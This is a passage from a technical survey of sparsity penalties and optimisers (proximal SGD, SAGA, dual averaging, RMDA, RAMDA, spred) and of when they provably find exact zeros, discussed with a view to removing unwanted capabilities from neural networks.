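2. Its gradient differs from its gradient at the solution by at most MD, so the gradient is at most λ − δ + MD in size.
3. After the gradient step, the weight is therefore at most D + (λ − δ + MD)/M in size, which equals λ/M + 2D − δ/M.
4. Soft-thresholding sets the weight to zero if its size is at most λ/M, and this is certain once D ≤ δ/(2M).

The distance never grows, so the weight is zero at every later step too. Close to the solution, soft-thresholding absorbs the remaining error completely.

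### How many steps it takes

Since (1 − μ/M)ᵏ is at most e^(−kμ/M), the distance falls to δ/(2M) after at most

κ ln(2MD₀/δ)

steps, where κ = M/μ is the condition number of the loss. This is the bound of Nutini and colleagues. They also bound how long a weight that is non-zero at the solution can be wrongly set to zero. If Δ is the size of the smallest such weight, this cannot happen after κ ln(D₀/Δ) steps. Until then, a wanted weight can drop to zero and come back.

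In the three-feature example from the previous section, the penalty is 0.1 and the third feature has a correlation of r with each of the two relevant ones. The curvature ranges from 1 − r√2 to 1 + r√2, and the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 2r). Starting with all weights at zero gives these results:

| Correlation r | Margin | Bound on steps | Step at which the third weight reaches zero for good |
|---|---|---|---|
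| 0.4 | 0.02 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.002 | 42 | 26 |
| 0.499 | 0.0002 | 58 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | never |

With r = 0.4, the third weight jumps to 0.45 on the first step because it helps predict the label while the other weights are still too small. It then falls steadily to zero.

A larger step size can be faster, and Nutini and colleagues show that 2/(M + μ) gives the best guaranteed rate of convergence. In the example with r = 0.4, this step size is 1, and their bound drops from 19 steps to about 9. The third weight now takes the values 0.7, 0, 0.204, 0 and 0.045 before settling at zero on the sixth step. Seeing a weight at zero once is therefore not evidence that it will stay there, even without randomness.

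The margin δ appears only inside the logarithm, so the condition number κ usually affects the bound more. With κ = 10,000 and 2MD₀/δ = 1,000,000, the bound is about 138,000 steps. Making the margin ten times smaller adds about 23,000 steps, while making the condition number ten times larger multiplies the bound by ten.

When a model has more weights than examples, the loss is flat in some directions, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. Weights can still reach zero, though. A weight with no effect on the retained data has no curvature, but its margin is λ, and it shrinks to zero at a constant rate. Nutini and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Liang and others that does not need strong convexity. That bound grows as 1/Σδᵢ², where δᵢ is the margin of weight i, so small margins require far more steps.

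### When the margin vanishes

At r = 0.5, the third weight's optimality condition holds with equality. The solution is still (0.9, 0.9, 0). Starting from zero with step size 1/M, the third weight rises to 0.527 and then shrinks by about 17% at every step. After 100 steps it is about four billionths, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

If the run starts from (1, 1, 0), the minimum of the loss without a penalty, the relevant weights approach 0.9 from above instead. The residual's correlation with the third feature then remains below the penalty, so the third weight stays at zero. Both runs converge to the same solution, but only this one has the solution's support.

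Poon, Liang and Schönlieb (2018), in *Local Convergence Properties of SAGA/Prox-SVRG and Acceleration*, found the same dependence on the starting point in a lasso with 16 weights. They chose the data so that the solution had two non-zero weights and seven of the zero weights had no margin. They ran the full-gradient method to machine accuracy from three starting points. One run found the right support, and another settled on the largest support that the zero margins allowed. The third kept changing its support until about step 190, then settled on one that was still too large.

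In real data, the margin δ is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it may well be very small because it is the smallest slack among all the zero weights. The more unwanted weights a model has, the more likely it is that at least one is close to its limit.

### Random batches

Training a large model does not involve computing the full gradient at every step. Proximal stochastic gradient descent draws one example or a small batch, takes a gradient step on its loss, and then soft-thresholds the result. Poon and colleagues use a very small lasso problem to show that this method does not have support identification.

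Their model has three weights and three training examples, each involving only one of the weights. The feature values are 1, √2 and √3, the labels are 2, √2/3 and √3/4, and the penalty is 1/3. The solution is (1, 0, 0), where the average gradients for the second and third weights are −2/9 and −1/4, so the margin is 1/12. The curvature lies between 1/3 and 1. Starting from ten times the solution, Nutini and colleagues' bound guarantees the right support after about 16 full-gradient steps.

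The gradients from single examples are larger than these averages. When the algorithm draws the second example, the gradient for the second weight is −2/3. The gradient step moves the weight from zero to 2η/3, and soft-thresholding then reduces it to η/3. Drawing the third example moves the third weight from zero to 5η/12. At every step, the algorithm draws one of these two examples with probability 2/3.

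Shrinking the step size makes the false weights smaller, but they keep appearing because the gradient step and the threshold shrink together. With steadily shrinking steps, the support is correct only after the algorithm has drawn the first example at least twice in a row, so late in training it is correct on at most one step in nine.

Poon and colleagues ran the method for a million steps to illustrate this. One run started with all three weights non-zero and another at ten times the solution. They plotted the number of non-zero weights at every 10,000th step, next to the result of the full-gradient method. About 667,000 of a million draws select the second or third example, and once the steps are small, each of those draws leaves an unwanted weight non-zero.

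Under this method, a zero weight stays at zero only while its gradient in every batch is at most λ in size. A planted trigger that never appears in the retained data meets this condition because its gradient is always zero. A feature that is irrelevant only on average may have a gradient larger than λ in some batches, though larger batches make this less likely because their gradients vary less.

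The plain subgradient method rarely produces exact zeros, while proximal stochastic gradient descent produces many but does not keep them. The subgradient method adds λ · sign(wᵢ) to the gradient and has no thresholding step, so a weight near zero keeps jumping across zero, as Fleuret pointed out, unless a step is exactly as long as the weight. If a weight does land on zero, the usual convention that sign(0) = 0 makes the penalty's gradient zero, and any nonzero loss gradient moves the weight away again.

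The proof for the full-gradient method shows that a single proximal update with the full gradient and step size 1/M restores all the zeros from any point within δ/(2M) of the solution. In the three-weight example, that distance is 1/24. A developer could therefore train on random batches and finish with one such update, using all the data. However, the developer would not normally know δ, and any further stochastic step could undo the result.

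### Variance reduction

The methods SAGA and Prox-SVRG make the gradient noise vanish as the weights converge. SAGA stores the most recent gradient it has computed for each training example. When it draws an example, it uses

new gradient − stored gradient + average of all stored gradients

in place of the new gradient alone. Near the solution, the new and stored gradients almost cancel, which leaves a close estimate of the full gradient. In the three-weight problem, drawing the second example gives −2/3 + 2/3 − 2/9 = −2/9 for the second weight. This is below the penalty of 1/3, so the weight stays at zero.

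Prox-SVRG saves memory by not storing a gradient for every example. It periodically computes the full gradient at a snapshot of the weights, and for the next P steps it corrects each new gradient using the same example's gradient at the snapshot. This requires more computation than SAGA, with three times as many gradient evaluations if P equals the number of examples.

Poon and colleagues prove that both methods identify the support after finitely many steps with probability 1. They assume that the loss is convex and averaged over a fixed set of examples, that its gradients do not change too quickly, and that the margin is positive at the solution the algorithm reaches. The step sizes must stay within set limits, such as 1/(3L) for SAGA, where L is the largest curvature of any single example's loss. Strong convexity is not necessary. The theorem also covers the group lasso penalty, but it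 gives no estimate of how many steps identification takes.

These assumptions suit a fixed dataset of moderate size. Storing a separate gradient for every example is impractical when both the examples and the weights number in the billions. Random changes to the examples, such as cropping or recolouring images, also break the assumption of a fixed set of losses.

### Averaging the gradients

Regularised dual averaging reduces the noise by averaging all the gradients since the start of training. Xiao proposed it after observing that proximal stochastic gradient descent gives less sparse solutions than the full-gradient method. In a common version, with ḡᵢ the average gradient for weight i after k steps and γ a tuning constant, the update is

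wᵢ = −(√k/γ) · sign(ḡᵢ) · max(0, |ḡᵢ| − λ)

The weight is exactly zero whenever its average gradient has magnitude at most λ. This threshold no longer shrinks with the step size, and the average becomes less noisy as training goes on.

In the three-weight problem, the third weight's gradient at zero is −3/4 on one example and zero on the other two, so its standard deviation is about 0.35. After 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.011, and the margin of 0.083 is more than seven times that. A margin ten times smaller would need roughly a hundred times as many steps for the same protection. With full gradients, the number of steps grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks, so small margins add far fewer steps.

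Lee and Wright proved that dual averaging finds the right support with high probability. According to Qiu, Jiang and Milzarek (2023), in *A Normal Map-Based Proximal Stochastic Gradient Method*, the proof requires the loss on each example to be convex, with a gradient that changes smoothly and stays within a fixed bound. The objective must also rise steeply enough around a unique minimum, and the margin must be positive. Squared error violates the bounded-gradient assumption unless the weights stay within a bounded region. On strongly convex problems, dual averaging also converges more slowly than SAGA or Prox-SVRG, with error falling as 1/k rather than geometrically.

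### A threshold that stays fixed

Qiu and colleagues propose a change to proximal stochastic gradient descent that needs neither stored gradients nor a full pass over the data. Their method keeps an auxiliary copy z of the weights and a fixed constant τ. With g the batch gradient at the current weights w, each step is

z ← z − η(g + (z − w)/τ)

w ← soft-threshold z by τλ

The step size η shrinks during training, but the threshold τλ does not. At the solution, the auxiliary value of a zero weight equals −τ times its loss gradient, and this value is at least τδ inside the threshold. Each batch moves the auxiliary value by an amount proportional to η, so once η is small enough, the noise can no longer push it past the threshold.

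In the three-weight problem with τ = 1, the third weight's auxiliary value settles around 1/4, below the threshold of 1/3. Drawing the third example raises this value by η/2, and drawing any other example lowers it by η/4. Each consecutive draw of the third example raises it slightly less than the one before. With η = 0.01, it would take 19 draws of the third example in a row to make the weight non-zero.

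Qiu and colleagues prove support identification with probability 1 without assuming a convex loss. Their proof requires a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, batch noise that averages to zero with bounded variance, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as k^(−γ) with γ above 2/3 and at most 1. The objective must belong to a broad class that includes most functions built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. The weights must stay bounded, and the margin must be positive at the point they converge to. The theorem does not bound the number of steps needed.

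They compared the methods on a convex problem that splits a video of 351 frames into a fixed background and a sparse array of moving parts, with an L1 penalty on the second component. Each batch had 8 frames. An accurate full-gradient solver set 93.8% of the sparse component's entries to zero. The stochastic methods gave these percentages of zeros, averaged over the last 100 of 2,000 steps and five runs:

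| Method | Steps shrink as k^(−2/3) | As k^(−3/4) | As k^(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal stochastic gradient descent | 79.8% | 78.5% | 53.8% |
| Fixed threshold, τ = 1 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Fixed threshold, τ = 2 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

Dual averaging produced 94.7% zeros with one tuning constant and 70.6% with another. The ordinary method left at least three times as many non-zero entries as the reference solution. These figures do not show whether the zeros were in the right places. The results also depend heavily on step sizes and tuning constants, even for methods with an identification theorem. Such a theorem describes what eventually happens, so it doesn't guarantee the right support after 2,000 steps.

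### Groups that overlap

All these methods rely on computing the thresholding step exactly, which is easy for L1 and for separate groups of weights, but not for groups that share weights. A weight between two hidden neurons is an outgoing weight of one and an incoming weight of the other, so the neuron-by-neuron groups that Michaud and colleagues used overlap in any network with more than one hidden layer.

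For overlapping groups, the proximal step has no closed-form solution, so an inner algorithm has to approximate it. The approximation can be close to zero without being exactly zero. In *Inexact Proximal-Gradient Methods with Support Identification*, Dai and Robinson (2022) designed an inner algorithm that still produces exact zeros. They proved that the full-gradient method using it eventually finds the support of a solution. To bound the number of steps this takes, they had to control the accuracy of each inner computation more tightly.

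## What changes in a deep network

The lasso results depend on a convex loss and a separate weight for each feature, and a deep network has neither. Its output depends on products of weights along paths from input to output, its loss can have many local minima, and a single weight can serve several features. Some guarantees still hold, but they describe which weights are zero at whatever point training reaches, or which whole inputs the network uses, not which capabilities it has.

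### Weights that multiply

The simplest deep network has one input, one hidden neuron with no non-linear function, and one output. If the two weights are a and b, the output is ab times the input, so the loss depends only on the product p = ab. The L1 penalty, however, depends on |a| + |b|. For a given p, this sum is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it is then

2√|p|

For a chain of L weights whose product is p, the smallest possible sum of their absolute values is L|p|^(1/L). When L is 2 or more, this function is not convex. Its slope is infinite at zero and decreases as |p| grows. The penalty for a product of 0.01 is 1% of the penalty for a product of 1 with one layer, 10% with two layers, 22% with three and 63% with ten. As depth grows, the penalty increasingly resembles the L0 penalty, which is the same for every non-zero value.

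Suppose the loss is ½(p − 1)² and the penalty constant λ is 0.1. The lasso, with p as a single weight, has one minimum at p = 0.9. With two weights, the objective is

½(p − 1)² + 0.2√p

for positive p, and it has two local minima, at p = 0 and at about p = 0.894. Zero is a minimum because √p rises faster than the loss falls when p is very small. The two minima are separated by a low hump at p ≈ 0.01.

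The starting point determines which minimum training reaches. If a and b both start at 0.1, each gradient step of size η adds 0.099η to each and soft-thresholding subtracts 0.1η, so they shrink to zero. If they both start at 0.11, the gradient step adds more than soft-thresholding subtracts, and p grows to 0.894. The first run ends at a much worse solution, with an objective of 0.5 instead of 0.195. The lasso would have reached 0.9 from either start.

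| Penalty λ | Lasso minimum | Local minima with two weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 and 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 and 0.619 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer slowly raises the penalty on a trained network, p shrinks smoothly to 1/3 and then drops to zero when λ passes about 0.385. Lowering the penalty afterwards does not restore p, because the gradient for each weight is a multiple of the other weight, and both gradients are zero when both weights are zero.

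This can help with removal. Suppose the loss is ½(p − c)², where p is the product of the weights and c is its best value. The lasso removes the feature only when λ is at least c. With a product of two weights, zero is the only minimum once λ exceeds 0.385c^(3/2). For c = 0.3 that threshold is 0.063, so a penalty of 0.1 removes the weakly supported feature from any starting point, while a feature with c = 1 can stay at 0.894. The lasso with the same penalty would leave the weaker feature at 0.2.

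A sparsity penalty applied from the start of training can stop a wanted feature from forming, because the feature's weights start out small. If the penalty is applied to a finished network, it can leave an unwanted feature's weights at a non-zero local minimum even when removing the feature would lower the objective, as at λ = 0.3 in the table.

### Normalisation

Many deep networks contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, takes each neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the neuron's incoming weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the sum, its mean and its standard deviation shrink by the same factor, and the result is unchanged. The L1 penalty on those weights therefore falls by 90% without removing any unwanted capability.

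This also undermines the idea of a solution with a definite pattern of zeros. Let w be the incoming weights of a normalised neuron. The loss stays the same when all of w grows or shrinks by a common factor, so its slope in that direction is zero:

Σ wᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ = 0

The loss doesn't depend on the scale of a normalised neuron's incoming weights, so Σwᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ = 0. At a stationary point under an L1 penalty, every non-zero weight has ∂L/∂wᵢ = −λ · sign(wᵢ), which would make the same sum −λΣ|wᵢ|. This is zero only if all the weights are zero, so no stationary point can include a normalised neuron with non-zero incoming weights.

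In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, which breaks the exact invariance once the weights are tiny. Gradients also grow as the weights shrink, and finite gradient steps increase the norm of the weights again, so training can reach a rough balance between shrinkage and growth. Soft-thresholding still produces zeros because it shrinks every weight by the same amount, so the relatively small ones reach zero first. But λ no longer determines how much a feature must reduce the loss to be kept.

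A developer can instead penalise the factor by which the normalisation layer multiplies each neuron's normalised output. When that factor reaches zero, the neuron's output is constant. But if another normalisation layer follows, it can cancel the effect of shrinking all these factors by the same proportion.

### Different zeros, same function

When a linear regression has more examples than features, and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, only one set of weights gives the best predictions. A deep network usually has many such sets. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, give several reasons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. When a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. In networks that use tanh instead of ReLU,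 reversing the sign of all a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

A penalty resolves the second of these ambiguities by shrinking the idle incoming weights. It cannot resolve the others, because swapping neurons or changing signs leaves the penalty the same. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, most of them with zeros in different places. There is therefore no single correct set of nonzero weights for training to find, and the zeros from two training runs cannot be compared weight by weight.

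The attention layers of language models, which combine information from different positions in a text, allow even more freedom because they use some pairs of weight matrices only through their product. Two 2×2 identity matrices have the identity as their product, and four of their eight weights are zero. If the matrices are instead a 45-degree rotation and its reverse, the product is the same but none of the weights is zero. The L1 penalty favours the identity matrices, whose weights have absolute values that sum to 4 rather than 5.66, but training still has to reach that solution.

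More important for removal, two networks can give identical outputs on every retained example and have equal penalties, yet differ on the forget set. As with identical features in a linear model, the objective has the same value for both, so minimizing it does not favor the network without the capability.

### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron outputs. This is known as superposition. For example, two neurons can carry three features with these directions:

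- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.866)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.866)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two neuron outputs by the matching components of that feature's direction, adding the results and applying a ReLU. When only feature 3 is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1. The other two readings are −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Two neurons can therefore represent all three features without error as long as only one is present at a time.

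Pruning a neuron cannot remove feature 3 alone. Removing the first neuron eliminates feature 1 and reduces the readings of the other two to three quarters of their strength. Removing the second reduces the readings of features 2 and 3 to a quarter, and each also produces a false reading of the other. Pruning single weights between layers cannot remove feature 3 alone either, because its direction is minus the sum of the other two directions. Any linear layer that passes on features 1 and 2 unchanged therefore also passes on feature 3, no matter which of the layer's weights are zero.

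A developer could still cut the weights that write feature 3 into the two neurons if those weights serve no other feature. This holds in the small example because each feature has its own input. In the middle of a deep network, the inputs to a layer are mixtures of features, so a weight there may not belong to any single feature.

An L1 penalty creates some pressure to separate features. If the retained data contain only features 1 and 2, the absolute values of the incoming weights in the arrangement above add up to 2.37. Giving each feature its own neuron reduces the sum to 2. Something similar may have happened in the bit-string experiment of Michaud and colleagues, where training under a group penalty moved the wanted skill into fewer neurons. The pressure has limited effect when handling the retained data requires more features than the network has neurons, which is one reason some researchers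 train transformers with few non-zero weights from the start.

### Identifying the zeros of a stationary point

Convex problems have methods that provably keep the right zeros even with random batches, and one of them, dual averaging, extends to deep networks. Huang and Lee (2021), in *Training Structured Neural Networks Through Manifold Identification and Variance Reduction*, propose a version with momentum called RMDA. Let gₖ be the batch gradient at step k, w⁰ the starting weights, and sₖ = ηₖ√k, where ηₖ is the step size. RMDA keeps two running sums:

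V = Σ sₖgₖ and α = Σ sₖ

With an L1 penalty, step t then has two parts:

w̃ = soft-threshold (w⁰ − V/√t) by λα/√t

w ← (1 − c)w + c w̃

The ratio V/α is a weighted average of all the gradients so far. As training continues, the influence of the starting weights fades, and a weight in w̃ is exactly zero whenever its average gradient is clearly below λ in size. The second part mixes the result with the previous weights, which acts as momentum and, according to Huang and Lee, greatly improves performance. This mixing also leaves traces of old non-zero values in w, so Huang and Lee raise c to 1 as training goes on. Unlike SAGA, the method doesn't store a gradient for each example, and it remains valid when images are randomly cropped or flipped.

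Huang and Lee prove that after finitely many steps w̃ has the same zeros as the point it converges to, with probability 1. The loss need not be convex. The main assumptions are:

- Each example's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, and the gradients have a bounded mean square.
- Each new gradient gets a shrinking share of the average, and the weights move by amounts that become negligible compared with that share.
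- The weights converge to a single point.
- At that point, every zero weight has a positive margin.

A ReLU network does not strictly meet the first condition, because its slope jumps where a neuron switches on. Huang and Lee assume the condition on the weights' movement and leave the question of when it holds to later work. Convergence to a single point is also doubtful for networks with normalisation, which have no suitable stationary point if the invariance is exact.

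When the assumptions do hold, the theorem covers whichever stationary point the run reaches, and no other sequence of weights converging to that point can end up with more zeros. In the product example, RMDA would correctly identify the zeros at p = 0 or the lack of them at p = 0.894, depending on where it converged. The RMDA paper states that it does not aim to select the best among several stationary structures.

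### How many zeros RMDA finds

To check the theorem, Huang and Lee generated data from models with known zeros. They used a logistic regression and a small network that started close to the true weights. All the methods they compared approached the true model, but only RMDA recovered its pattern of zeros.

The table below shows results for image classifiers trained with a group penalty. Each cell gives the accuracy on held-out images, followed by the share of weight groups that were entirely zero. VGG19 and ResNet50 are standard image networks, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ProxSGD is proximal stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and ProxSSI is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

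| Task | No penalty | ProxSGD | ProxSSI | RMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 92.4%, 72.6% | 92.5%, 81.1% | 93.6%, 86.4% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 92.4%, 76.8% | 94.1%, 74.8% | 94.3%, 83.0% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 79.1% | 75.5%, 51.8% | 74.5%, 32.8% | 76.1%, 57.7% |

RMDA had the highest accuracy and the most zeros of the three penalised methods in these tasks. Its sparsity was steady in the last epochs (passes through the data), while that of the other two fluctuated. However, the researchers tuned the penalty constant separately for each method, so the methods were minimising different objectives, which makes the comparison less direct.

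The logistic regression on handwritten digits is clearer evidence. RMDA set 56.5% of the groups to zero, compared with 38.8% for ProxSGD and 39.5% for ProxSSI. The problem is convex, and all three methods used the same penalty and reached 91.3% accuracy, so the extra zeros come from the algorithm and not from a different solution.

Huang and Lee also compared RMDA, using an ordinary L1 penalty, with RigL, a pruning method that removes and regrows weights during training. With about 98% of ResNet50's weights at zero, RMDA reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and RigL reached 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, RMDA reached 74.3% and RigL 70.9%, compared with 74.6% for the network without pruning or a penalty. These are single runs, but they suggest that a penalty can compete with direct pruning when the optimiser handles it well.

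### Adaptive step sizes

Developers usually train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. *Regularized Adaptive Momentum Dual Averaging with an Efficient Inexact Subproblem Solver* (Huang and Lee, 2024) extends RMDA to this setting. Its method, RAMDA, also keeps a weighted sum of squared gradients and divides each weight's update by roughly the cube root of that sum.

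Under a group penalty, the different scales mean that the weights in a block no longer shrink by a common factor, so the thresholding step has no closed-form solution. RAMDA approximates it with a few inner proximal steps and requires the errors to shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. With this condition, Huang and Lee prove identification under much the same assumptions as for RMDA, plus a bound on the average fourth power of the gradients. They again assume that the weights converge, and describe proving this as a challenge for future work.

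They tested the method on three larger tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, predicting text with the early transformer language model Transformer-XL, and generating speech with Tacotron2. The measure for text prediction is perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 23 corresponds to an even choice among 23 words. The table gives performance followed by group sparsity, this time weighted by the number of weights in each group. ProxGen is an earlier adaptive proximal method.

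| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Transformer-XL perplexity | Tacotron2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.1% | 23.0 | 0.39 |
| ProxSGD | 73.5%, 17.5% | 27.4, 33.1% | 0.50, 34.3% |
| ProxGen | 74.2%, 20.3% | 27.5, 30.5% | 0.45, 45.6% |
| RMDA | 74.5%, 25.2% | 27.1, 36.0% | 0.46, 45.9% |
| RAMDA | 74.5%, 29.2% | 27.0, 36.2% | 0.44, 52.9% |

RAMDA has the best results among the penalised methods, though its lead over RMDA on the language task is small. In a smaller test with ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, however, ProxGen reached 74.0% accuracy and RAMDA 71.2%, with almost the same sparsity.

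Performance on the wanted task falls considerably. Setting about a third of Transformer-XL's penalised weights to zero raised its perplexity by 17%. The experimenters also exempted biases, normalisation layers and embedding layers from the penalty, as is common. A language model's embedding layer turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, so information about rare or dangerous subjects can remain there.

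Both methods apply to weights or groups of weights. The experiments measured the number of zeros and the performance on the training task, but not which other abilities the network had lost. Even if every zero were guaranteed to be correct for the point that training reached, the remaining weights might still be able to produce an unwanted behaviour.

### An L1 penalty without thresholding

The product example used an L1 penalty on both factors. With an L2 penalty, the result is different. Since u² + w² is never less than 2|uw|, the smallest value of

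κ(u² + w²)

for a given product v = uw is 2κ|v|. An L2 penalty on two factors therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on their product. Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, use this to avoid soft-thresholding altogether. Their method replaces every weight v by a product uw and trains u and w by ordinary gradient descent with L2 penalties. For a group of weights, one extra number u multiplies the whole block.

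This provably works for any differentiable loss, convex or not. At every stationary point the two factors are equal in size, and every local minimum of the new objective corresponds to a local minimum of the original L1 objective, and vice versa. The new objective therefore adds no bad minima, but it keeps all the old ones. If we apply spred to both a and b in the product example, with κ = 0.05, the minima are still at p = 0 and p ≈ 0.894.

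The equivalence applies to the minima but not to the path training takes to reach them. A weight that the retained data do not use has no loss gradient, so each of its factors shrinks by the same proportion at every step and their product never reaches exactly zero. In the first section's example, soft-thresholding took 10,000 steps to reduce an unused weight from 0.1 to zero. Under spred, the weight is still about 0.08 after 10,000 steps and needs roughly 230,000 to fall to 0.001, half as many as with a plain L2 penalty. To save time, Ziyin and Wang suggest stopping early and pruning weights below a small threshold, often around 0.001 for neural networks.

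On a lasso problem with a known answer, spred matched the exact solution, while plain gradient descent on the L1 objective never produced a sparse one. Another experiment used spred to select genes for six medical classification tasks. A typical dataset had about 300 samples and 40,000 gene measurements. Each gene had one multiplier, shared by a linear model and a small neural network, so the penalty could drop the gene from both at once. This combination was more accurate than a standard non-linear selection method on five of the six datasets. On one breast cancer dataset, it reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for the standard method and 12.6% for a network trained by gradient descent on the L1 objective. These accuracy results do not establish whether spred selected the right genes.

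On CIFAR-10, spred kept the accuracy of ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, above 90% with only one weight in 500 left. Other methods kept five times as many weights at the same accuracy. Spred also works on networks that are already trained, by splitting each weight into two factors, each the square root of the weight's size. Ziyin and Wang compressed ResNet50 this way to 80% zeros and report better ImageNet accuracy than earlier methods, provided they started from the better of two pretrained networks.

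These results make an L1 penalty practical in large networks. Training ResNet18 with spred took less than 5% more time per step. Heavy compression is only indirect evidence that the penalty can remove a capability. A network with one weight in 500 left has presumably lost many abilities, but nobody checked which ones in these experiments.

### A convex form for two-layer networks

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, use the same identity to rewrite the training of some small networks as a convex problem. These networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an L2 penalty on all the weights. If a neuron has incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, multiplying u by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The smallest penalty among these equivalent versions is proportional to ‖u‖ · |a|. Ordinary weight decay therefore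 acts as a group penalty on whole neurons, and it can set a neuron's contribution to exactly zero at the minimum.

The ReLU still makes the problem non-convex. Pilanci and Ergen deal with this by listing every set of training examples on which a neuron could be active. For each of these activation patterns, the ReLU is a fixed linear operation on the training data. They replace the network with a group lasso that has two blocks of weights for each pattern, one for positive and one for negative outgoing weights. Linear constraints keep each block consistent with its pattern. If the original network has enough hidden neurons, the two problems have the same optimal value, and each non-zero block in the solution gives one neuron of an optimal network. The number of hidden neurons needed is at most one more than the number of training examples.

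The number of patterns limits practical use because it grows exponentially with the number of independent input dimensions, though only polynomially with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 10 dimensions, there can be about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. The paper suggests sampling some of them at random, but this gives up the guarantee of a global minimum for the full problem.

As in the argument from missing support, a global minimum contains no neuron that is inactive on all the retained data, such as the detector of a planted trigger. But the theorem does not limit what the remaining neurons do on other inputs. Two inputs can activate the same neuron for different reasons, and the activation patterns cover only training examples. The solution also may not be unique. If two neurons have incoming weights in the same direction and outgoing weights of the same sign, merging them changes neither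 the function nor the penalty, so global minima can differ in their number of neurons.

### Selecting inputs

Dinh and Ho avoid the ambiguity of hidden neurons by asking only which inputs the network uses. Swapping hidden neurons reorders the weights leaving an input but doesn't change whether they are all zero. Dinh and Ho apply the two-stage adaptive lasso to the group of weights leaving each input, with an ordinary group penalty in the first fit.

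They prove that the probability of keeping exactly the relevant inputs approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The proof uses the fact that a network matching the true function still matches it, with a lower penalty, after all the weights from irrelevant inputs are set to zero. The first fit must therefore give those inputs smaller and smaller weights as the data grow, and their penalty in the second fit becomes large enough to remove them. The theorem needs no irrepresentable condition and allows the network to be larger than the one that generated the data. Dinh and Ho (2020) had proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*.

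The result also requires the functions in the network to be analytic, which includes tanh but not ReLU. The size of the network must stay fixed while the amount of data grows, and the data must cover a region of input space with no perfect correlations. The result describes the global minimum of the objective, which training may never find.

The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 examples and 50 inputs, of which 10 were relevant. They used networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The adaptive version selected exactly the right inputs in 63 runs, whereas the ordinary group lasso never did. The group lasso kept every relevant input but also at least one that was irrelevant, except in one run where both methods returned a constant model. When the adaptive version failed, it had usually dropped relevant inputs.

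This is the closest result for deep networks to the lasso's selection theorems, but a capability seldom corresponds to an input. A language model receives harmless and dangerous requests through the same inputs, so dropping any of them would affect both. The theorem would also guarantee that the network keeps a misleading but predictive input, such as the grass in the cow example.

### Choosing the number of zeros in advance

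In a deep network, it is difficult to predict how many weights a given λ will remove. This is especially true of Bregman methods, which accumulate gradients in a separate variable v, and soft-threshold that variable to obtain the weights. With an L1 penalty and a scaling constant δ, the usual update is

v ← v − η ∂L/∂w

w ← δ · soft-threshold v by λ

*Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) describes the second line as a pruning step inside the optimiser. The update follows the gradient of the loss alone, so λ controls when a weight can become non-zero but does not keep pushing it towards zero afterwards. A weight that starts at zero stays there until its accumulated gradient exceeds λ. *Linearized Bregman Iterations for Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses AdaBreg, a variant that adds Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares.

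In *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026) adjust λ during training according to how far the share of zero weights is from a target. Their method converged faster early in training than one with a fixed λ tuned in advance. Its final equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was as low or lower. The sparse models were also more robust than dense ones on data unlike the training data.

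The method controls how many weights are zero, but not which ones. This is a particular problem when removing a capability from a finished network. If the retained data do not use a weight, its gradient is zero, so v does not change and the weight does not shrink while λ is constant. Raising λ removes the weights with the smallest values of v first, whether or not the retained data use them. A removed weight can grow back only if the retained data use it, because otherwise it has no gradient to accumulate. An unused weight with a large v remains in the network until λ exceeds v, and training may reach its target share of zeros first.

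## Spurious features in image classifiers

A sparsity penalty cannot selectively remove a spurious feature that helps predict the label in the training data, so the developer has to change the data as well. With image classifiers, some researchers have frozen a trained network and refit only its last layer, with an L1 penalty, on images whose backgrounds no longer predict the label. Others have searched the whole network for a subnetwork that does not use the background. Both methods can greatly reduce errors on unusual images, but most of the improvement comes from the changed data, and the classifier often still uses the spurious feature to some extent.

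### What a biased classifier has learned

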